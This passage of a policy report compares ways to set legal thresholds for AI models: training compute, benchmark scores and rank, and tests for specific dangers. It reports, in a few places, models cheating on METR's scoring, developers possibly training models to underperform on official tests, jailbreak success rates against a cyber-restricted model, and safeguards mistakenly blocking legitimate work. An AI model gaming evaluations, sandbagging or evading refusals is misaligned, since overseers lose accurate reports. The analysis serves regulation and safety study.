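The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time, most predictably because algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years and three months. If the rate has held for the three years since Executive Order 14110, a developer could now match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 by using about 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. The estimate comes from older language models, and the current rate could be quite different.

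Distillation is faster but depends on someone else having built a stronger model first. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes 4.8 × 10^19 operations by the formula, about 1/15,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. The EU's method would add the compute used to write the answers, perhaps 2 × 10^20 operations if the stronger model has 100 billion parameters. The total is still tiny because the much larger amount of compute used to train the stronger model doesn't seem to count towards the smaller one.

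In January 2025, DeepSeek used distillation to improve six small open models, fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. By the company's own tests, the one with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Distillation can transfer one skill and leave others behind, so this result doesn't make the small model better in general, but one dangerous skill may be enough to create the risk a rule is meant to prevent.

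Ordinary fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve performance by as much as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is below the EU threshold, and fine-tuning that uses another 1% of that compute leaves it there. With a fivefold gain, though, it would perform like a model trained with 4 × 10^25. Some methods need hardly any training. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from 2024, describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI merged open models into one that beat each of its components on benchmarks.

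Heim and Koessler reply that developers can improve the larger models in the same ways, so the ranking mostly stays the same, and that a regulator can set the threshold lower to leave a margin. This is a good reply if the purpose is to find the most capable models of the day, but the ranking doesn't matter if the purpose is to find every model that can help someone make a weapon.

Developers and users can also use more compute when the model runs. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and have a program select the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens limits based on size or training compute, because a model below the limit could then perform like one above it. It reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing that performance kept improving as run-time compute rose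 10,000-fold. But it also argues that a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Models need suitable training, and developers need to do further research, before the extra compute becomes useful.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length, but it doesn't measure this. Gundlach and colleagues describe a simple model of the tradeoff, in which halving the training compute and doubling the run-time compute leaves performance unchanged. Under that model, Ansari's hundredfold reduction in training compute would require a hundred times as much run-time compute for every answer. The added cost would be significant for a company with millions of customers, but it might not deter someone who wants one good answer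 to one dangerous question.

In a September paper, Ansari compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none imposes duties based on run-time compute. The thresholds in the American state laws also count only operations used in training. Counting run-time compute as well would be awkward, because the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. For open-weight models, such a rule would be nearly impossible to enforce, since people can run them on their own machines.

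### Moving the line

A legislature can respond to better algorithms by changing the limit, and several of these laws provide for that. Deciding whether to raise or lower it is harder.

A compute threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise with training compute, which Heim and Koessler estimate grows about fourfold a year. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to fall by a factor of 2.8 a year to keep pace with better algorithms. Starting from 10^26 operations, the first threshold would be 1.6 × 10^27 after two years and the second about 1.3 × 10^25, which is lower by a factor of about 125.

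The EU Act leans towards the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that one group of researchers therefore recommends raising the EU line to 10^26. But raising the line also exempts models between the old and new lines, which are no less dangerous than before. They may pose less risk if hospitals, banks and software companies have improved their defences in the meantime. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason for lowering a line more slowly than algorithms improve, or even raising it.

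Hyperdimensional argues that a compute threshold works badly whether it rises with the frontier or stays fixed. If it rises, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same ability with less compute. If it stays fixed, it gradually covers much of the industry. The newsletter also contrasts compute with bank size, which triggers extra supervision under banking law. Banks generally want to grow, but AI companies already want to use less compute for the same result, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to.

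The second half of this dilemma has become more serious since 2024, as the forecast number of covered models shows. How serious the first half is depends on how far behind the smaller companies are. A rule on the largest models has some value if it gives everyone else even six months' warning of what is coming, although it doesn't stop the smaller models when they arrive.

### Risks that don't depend on scale

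Some dangerous models fall far below all of these thresholds. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that NTIA connected with abuse imagery, lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the training took no more than about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. The EU threshold is at least 59 times the compute used, and the American threshold is at least 590 times.

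Like a parameter limit, a compute limit low enough to cover image models that can make abuse imagery would also cover a great many harmless models, because the compute used to train an image model has little to do with whether people can make such imagery with it. The usual argument for a compute limit, that bigger training runs produce more dangerous abilities, doesn't apply when a small run is enough to produce the ability.

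Specialised biological models raise a similar difficulty because, as Heim and Koessler report, they generally use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. NTIA's *Public Safety* says that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" belong in the discussion. Other harms, such as breaches of copyright or privacy, can come from a model of any size, and Heim and Koessler would address them with rules for all general-purpose models. They would add rules for the use of AI in hiring, since an employer can discriminate with a very small model.

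## Limits set by benchmark scores or leaderboard rank

A benchmark score measures what a finished model can do, rather than its parameter count or the compute used to train it. A limit based on scores could therefore cover a small distilled model that a compute limit misses. But turning a score into a legal threshold involves a series of choices, and each one changes which models are covered.

### From a score to a legal line

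The drafter has to choose a test, a version of it, the testing conditions and a cut-off score. *MMLU* (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years one of the most widely quoted tests, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. The choice of test matters a lot because a model can do well on MMLU and badly on a coding test. The drafter has to name a version because the people who maintain tests correct mistakes and replace questions. The conditions include how many worked examples the model sees first, whether it may use tools and how many attempts it gets.

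Scores also contain some luck, because another set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different result. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the typical size of this variation is:

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

For a model that scores 70%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, 2 points on a 500-question test and 7 points on a 43-question test. On a short test, two equally able models could easily fall on opposite sides of a score limit.

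### The 70% line of 2023

The Center for AI Policy (2023), then a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal licensing system for "frontier AI". A model would fall into that class if it scored at least 70% on MMLU or exceeded a limit on parameters, training cost or training data.

When readers of the online forum LessWrong asked why the Center had chosen 70%, it explained that Llama 2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 68.9%. Anyone who wanted a weaker model could use Llama 2 instead, so the Center saw little point in regulating weaker models and set the threshold just above Llama 2's score. This argument from marginal risk ties the threshold to whatever models people can download in a given month. The Center thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, and it did not claim that a model scoring 70% was dangerous. It wanted the government to have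 the power to refuse a licence well before a model could cause a catastrophe.

The margin above Llama 2 was only 1.1 points. A critic who posts as Bleys replied that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 and were "laughably far from threats". Bleys didn't list them, but 1.1 points is a small gain for fine-tuning, so the claim is plausible. Bleys added that GPT-4 could reach 89 with careful prompts and an adjustment for errors in MMLU, which illustrates how much a score can depend on how the test is run and graded.

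Other critics worried that the proposal covered too many models. One found 3,276 results for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face and expected the government to have to review every one. Many of those presumably scored below 70%, as the original did, but the proposal covered them under a separate criterion for models trained on more than a trillion tokens. The Center dropped that criterion after the complaints. Another critic predicted that an agency with thousands of applications would either approve them without real scrutiny or become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish.

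The Center replied that its definition set the limits of the agency's authority, and that the agency would not restrict every model within them. It promised to exempt existing open models, provide a fast track for clearly harmless models, and move to a tiered system in which the lower tiers would only have to report. That design is reasonable if the fast track is fast, but it means the MMLU score only determines who has to apply.

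Bleys suggested that an agency instead set the line each year as a percentage of the best model's score. If the percentage is 80 and the best model scores 50%, the line is at 40%, and only models fairly close to the best are above it. Once the best model scores 100%, the line is at 80% and can't rise further, so the class grows as weaker models catch up.

### China's draft export catalogue

China has proposed using rank to set limits on AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of 6 and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

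Accounts of the draft differ on how its tests for large models combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a restriction on models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead treat important data as a trigger of its own, and so does another law firm's analysis, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). On their reading, a separate entry covers the core technology of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

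- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also treats the three tests as alternatives and quotes the draft's Chinese wording. The lawyers' reading is safer to rely on. A company exporting a 3-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages would need a licence under the lawyers' version but not under Bloomberg's.

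"Important data" is the Chinese regulators' term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model from the important-data entry if such data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model's output does not reproduce the important data. It also exempts models whose important data anyone can lawfully obtain. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that neither exemption applies to the core-technology entry, so a model exempt from the important-data entry can still need a licence.

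The three alternative tests select very different models. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10^26 training operations as of 20 October. The largest used about 2 × 10^25. Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The results differ because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Judging by its name, another of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. By the usual formula, its developer would need to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

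The size test will probably cover more models soon. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk expects several other Chinese companies to pass 2 trillion with their next releases, though it notes that they could design models to stay just below that size.

### Who counts as top ten

Rank is the vaguest of the tests. A note in the draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. It gives an open-ended list of dimensions: overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume, safety performance and training efficiency. According to ChinaTalk, the draft names no ranking body, and a top-ten place on any one dimension could be enough to meet the test.

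A popular but mediocre model could therefore qualify on call volume. So could a model that ranks among the world's safest, which is an odd reason to restrict it if the purpose is to prevent misuse. The list makes more sense as protection for valuable technology, and ChinaTalk does place the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly about intellectual property. (The commerce ministry gives national security as a reason for the changes.)

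With enough rankings, most good models will appear in the top ten of at least one. If a model had a 10% chance of making the top ten on each of 20 independent lists, its chance of appearing on at least one would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real rankings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 10%.

Some leaderboards also rank few models. HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* reports a ranking of only 21 models by SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language evaluation, so the top ten made up nearly half the field. Four foreign models led, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, had nearly equal scores around fifth place. If SuperCLUE counts as mainstream, all three would need a licence, even though no DeepSeek model has 2 trillion parameters.

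The evaluation had 492 questions across six kinds of task. In coding, Qwen3.7-Max was less than 2 points behind the leading foreign models. If the six parts were equal in size, each had 82 questions, and the standard error for a score of 70% would be about 5 points. A gap of less than 2 points is therefore too small to rank models reliably, but near tenth place it would decide who needs a licence.

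The ministries could have tied the test to a fixed method. 国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), a Chinese national standard for evaluating large models, sets out measures of understanding and generation, along with test methods and data. A threshold based on this standard would be easier for a company to check in advance than a place on an unnamed leaderboard, but it would go out of date faster.

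### Exemptions and the duty to register

The commerce ministry describes the scope as "precise and limited" and says most AI technology will remain free to export. In answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it bases this claim on the technical indicators in most entries, the exemptions, and a promise to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. The compute and parameter limits are precise, but the rank test is not, and the case for calling it limited depends mostly on the exemptions.

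Those exemptions are wide. The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On infrastructure abroad | Licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
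| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| By a technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

*China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, explains that an automatic licence is meant to let exports go ahead on registration. If so, a developer could publish a restricted model's weights after a filing, which would put the technology in the public domain and outside the controls. Most of the burden would fall on private licensing deals and on foreign cloud companies that host Chinese models. For safety, public releases should face the heavier burden, because a contract with one cloud company exposes the weights to far fewer people than a public download does.

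*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers. He also said it was unclear what the expedited process would mean in practice. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule is final.

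Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, and must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put Chinese technology under foreign control. It also applies to exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If it is, they file details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and suggests that Beijing is gathering data to decide what to license.

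Registration seems to have been quick so far for at least two companies. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a state broadcaster's social media account wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. That took six days at most. However, state media have an interest in showing that the system works, and two large companies may be able to register faster than an unknown startup.

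The comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin said that the list of technologies and the activities companies must register were both still unsettled. The interim duty was still in force. The three capability tests therefore remain proposals, and the ministries could still name the ranking bodies or drop the rank test.

### When the test stops working

A legal threshold based on a benchmark score can fail even if it is carefully defined, because benchmarks go out of date quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% at launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

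Suppose a legislature had set a threshold of 50% when the benchmark launched, ten times the best score at the time. The threshold would have covered no model that summer and at least one 14 months later. By then it would have been nearly useless for distinguishing the top models by capability, since a threshold can't be raised above 100%.

The two percentages also come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a law referred only to "FrontierMath Tier 4", companies and officials would be left to argue over which set counts. If it specified the original set, officials would have to keep using that set even though Epoch had since corrected it.

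A model's benchmark score can depend as much on the software around it as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that presents the task to a model and passes back its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view. A legal threshold of 80% would cover the model only with the second harness.

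The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, and the foundation treats that score as the like-for-like one. But someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best set-up available, so the higher score is more relevant for judging danger. If a law used the highest score anyone had obtained, a model with published weights could exceed the limit months after release because somebody had written a better harness, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

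Benchmark scores can also be wrong because the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real software and runs automatic checks on their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, as Epoch reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is 16.4% of the whole test. If a model solved every problem correctly but the checks rejected its solutions to all 82, it would score 83.6%, and a legal threshold of 85% would not cover it.

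OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model could therefore exceed the threshold by remembering solutions, even if it could not fix unfamiliar software. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, but a statute that relied on it would remain in force until the legislature changed it. If scores had legal consequences, a developer would also have a stake in whether a test was found faulty, so a regulator would want someone else to audit it.

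### Rank and danger

A model's rank can fall without the model becoming less dangerous, because rank depends on other models. Suppose a model ranks eighth in the world and can help a novice break into a company's network. Over the next six months, competitors release five better models, and the first model drops to thirteenth. Its weights haven't changed and it gives the novice the same help as before, but a restriction on the top ten models no longer covers it.

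The best answer to this is that the model's *marginal* risk may have fallen, since blocking it achieves little if the five newer models are just as easy to get and misuse. But a ranking doesn't measure access. The five newer models could be closed, with companies that monitor use and suspend accounts, and the thirteenth-ranked model could still be the strongest one that anyone can download. China's test compares models worldwide, so a Chinese open-weight model could drop out of the top ten because American companies had improved their closed models.

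A top-ten rule also covers ten models per list, however many are dangerous. It would still cover ten if none of the leading models could do serious harm, and it would leave out 40 if 50 of them could. Combining several lists increases the total, but the total still doesn't depend on how many models are dangerous.

Timing is also a problem, because a company can't know before training how its model will rank against what rivals release in the meantime. Under a test that applies "at the time of export", a deal to license a model's weights could need no export licence when the parties sign it but need one by delivery. A new model has no public ranking unless the developer has already offered it through an API. The developer could therefore publish the weights before anyone had ranked them, and the test would miss the models where it matters most.

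### What scores and ranks do well

Benchmark scores reflect ability more directly than training compute does. A sensible general test would rank Llama 3 8B above Falcon 180B, although Falcon used more compute. Scores can also show the effects of distillation and fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can run the test, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's report, as it does for training compute.

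Customers use general benchmarks such as MMLU or coding tests to choose products, so a developer that hides its model's ability by training it to fail one also makes the model look worse than competing models. A developer could still try to make its model underperform only in the official test, which is a reason for regulators to use unannounced questions.

A limit based on rank also stays current without amendment. Fine-tuned models had passed the Center for AI Policy's 70% threshold before the bill advanced, while a "top ten" rule will still cover leading models in five years. Rank also keeps the number of covered models small as the industry grows, whereas a fixed compute limit covers more each year. Using a single named ranking, with a fixed date each year and a rule for new releases, would avoid much of the vagueness in China's draft.

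These are good reasons to use scores or rank to choose models for a closer look, especially alongside a compute limit that can apply before training. They are weaker reasons to ban a release, because a general score also counts abilities that have little to do with harm. For example, the AI dashboard described in *AISN #66*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, has an index of text abilities that combines five benchmarks, which include coding and computer system administration but also text-based adventure games.

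Suppose a limit is based on a model's average score across five tests. One model scores 90 on systems administration and 50 on each of the other four tests, and another scores 58 on all five. Both average 58, so the limit would treat them the same, although the first would be much more useful to someone attacking a network.

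## Limits set by tests for specific dangers

A test of hacking ability alone would distinguish the two models that can't be told apart by their average scores. Danger-specific limits use tests like this one. Someone decides which harm to prevent, works out what ability a model would need to contribute to it, and tests for that ability. AI companies already apply such limits to their own models, and the US Congress is considering several bills that would put some into law.

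### From a harm to a limit

A test for a specific danger starts with a harm, such as criminals shutting down a hospital's computers. The next step is *threat modelling*, or working out who would attempt this, what steps they would take and where they currently fail. Suppose the criminals can get into badly defended networks but not well-defended ones, because they can't find security flaws that the software's makers don't already know about. The ability they lack is finding such flaws and writing code that exploits them. Testers give the model well-defended systems and see whether it can do this. Finally, a rule attaches a consequence to the result. For example, the developer of a model that succeeds might have to add safeguards or keep the weights private.

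The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the large American developers do this. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies' analysts also start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it.

Most of these companies use two thresholds in sequence. The first is for the model's abilities. One of Meta's examples is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that could help someone develop a biological weapon. If a model crosses the first threshold, the company applies a second, for the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. The same model can pass this second test as a hosted service and fail it as an open-weight release, because users can't remove the safeguards from a hosted service.

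A mistake about what holds criminals back carries through to any limit based on the resulting test. If the main obstacle for ransomware criminals is laundering the ransom, even an accurate test of hacking measures the wrong ability.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a stated ability that triggers duties or limits. A *risk threshold* is a limit on expected harm:

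*risk = probability of the harm × its severity*

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

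A risk threshold is closer to what matters, because an ability is dangerous only to the extent that it leads to harm. Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. The model adds 100 × 0.002 × 10,000, or 2,000, expected deaths a year. If only 10 groups tried, the same model would add 200. A risk threshold also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently, since the risks from hacking and from pathogens can both be measured in expected deaths.

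Nobody knows these numbers. Engineers can work from records of how often parts fail, but there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. If the number of groups, the added chance of success and the deaths per attack could each be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 2 million, rather than the estimated 2,000. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose the lower figures.

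Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when they make decisions about a model. In 2024 the companies seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when society's defences would stop most attacks.

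### The companies' own frameworks

By mid-2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum had published a safety framework, which sets out the member's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The Forum found growing agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced hacking; and autonomous behaviour, such as a model acting against its developer's intentions or automating AI research.

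The frameworks differed more on what to do when other models already pose the same danger, an important question for marginal risk.

| Company | Treatment of danger from other models and tools, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compared a model's initial risk with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable ones, provided it disclosed the change and confirmed that overall risk did not meaningfully rise |
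| Google | Might make adoption of its protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | Counted only "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools or models |
| Microsoft | Counted the help a model gave beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Counted "material" help beyond public research and existing tools |

A fixed baseline is consistent, but a careful company may lose customers to a careless one for no gain in safety. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, a rule might let each company release a model that raises the risk of an attack by up to 5% over what is already available. Ten successive releases that each raise it by 4% would all comply, but together they would raise it by 48%.

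Under these frameworks, the company also writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it can rewrite the threshold later. OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, just as one of its models approached the highest cyber level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and restrictions on a function

That model was GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the two alternative conditions for a "Critical" cybersecurity rating in OpenAI's framework. A model meets the first if, without human intervention, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) It meets the second if someone can give it just a broad goal and it then works out a new way to attack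 well-defended targets and carries out the whole attack.

Neither condition is a test score, and Astra's results show why. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had met some of the answers in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, so OpenAI made a cautious judgement when it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

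OpenAI released the model anyway, two days after announcing the rating, but restricted one function. The general version refuses advanced hacking work. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for that work, with wider access for defenders to follow. This can be much less disruptive than restricting the whole model, because someone who uses Astra to draft contracts or analyse sales figures loses very little.

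However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Defenders are also likely to be harmed most, as Hugging Face was when closed models refused to help it.

Users can also get around the restriction. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in a series of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further defences, including software that screens requests and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. These defences all depend on the company running the model,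 so for an open-weight model, restricting a function can't replace restricting the release.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to make the case to a federal court.

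This trigger resembles a risk threshold, but it specifies a severity and no probability, so a judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be. The severity is fairly low. By comparison, the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

The bill is narrow mainly because of the word "imminent". Someone who downloads a model to help make a pathogen may need a year in a laboratory before anyone is in danger. The government can keep the weights private only by acting before they are released, when a court could reasonably find that no attack was imminent. The test works better for a hosted model because a judge can still order the company to switch it off when an attack becomes imminent.

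The bill might also apply to few developers. It is a legislative version of a framework that Anthropic published in June, which covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The developer must also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps those conditions, a small company's model could meet the danger test and still not be covered.

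Critics mostly compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. CFO Dive reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model on its own written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like the draft, the bill requires the risk to be imminent, but officials wouldn't have to go to a judge first. Companies would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes four kinds of incident, three of which involve no actual harm, so officials would learn about near misses.

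Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's version might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects that the outside evaluators would not need a licence. According to Stanciuc, Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

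Bullock also offers the best defence of the bill. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he points out that broad rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June on the government's orders. That gives the company a self-interested reason to want a judge involved, though it could still be a good reason.

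Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Its chief executive went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and audits. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that under the proposal audits could block an unsafe model, companies could not train or deploy more capable systems without meeting matching safety standards, and states could be stricter than the federal minimum. Such a rule would deal with the problem of imminence by placing the burden on the developer before release, but someone would still have to write the standards.

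### Test results and real harm

Even a well-chosen test measures a model's ability under test conditions, which may differ from what people can do with the model. Hong and colleagues reported the most direct evidence of this in February 2026. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

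Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models helped novices complete the sequence, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, AI could have done anything from lowering the success rate by 9 percentage points to raising it by 6, which would nearly double it. After seeing the data, the researchers estimated that novices with AI succeeded at a typical single task 1.4 times as often as those without it, again with a wide margin of error.

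The trial gives regulators a reason not to treat a model's good written answers about biology as proof that a novice could use it to make a weapon. A capability threshold based on such answers could cover models that don't pose this danger. But the models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and the result doesn't apply to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack.

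The scoring method can also change a test's result greatly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Companies and researchers use it to judge how much a model could do on its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A law that covered models with time horizons above 40 hours, the length of a working week, would apply to this model under every scoring method except the one that gave 11.3 hours.

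A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the run as a failure. But if the concern is loss of control, the ability to find a way around the rules is itself worrying. A statute that used such a measure would have to specify how to treat cheating.

### What danger-specific tests miss

These tests cover only dangers that somebody has listed. As Politico described it, the trigger in Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, so a model that helped someone kill 60 people with nerve gas might not meet it. Lists also change. Koessler and colleagues found persuasion among the abilities in companies' 2024 policies, but it was not among the Forum's areas of agreement a year later. Those areas also left out abuse imagery, which had prompted NTIA's warning.

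Companies usually address this with an open-ended search, in which they watch how people use their models and consult experts in fields that their frameworks don't yet cover. This can find a danger that nobody expected, though often only after release, and a developer can't watch what people do with downloaded weights. A law could add a general clause for other dangers of similar severity, but developers would then be less sure what it covers.

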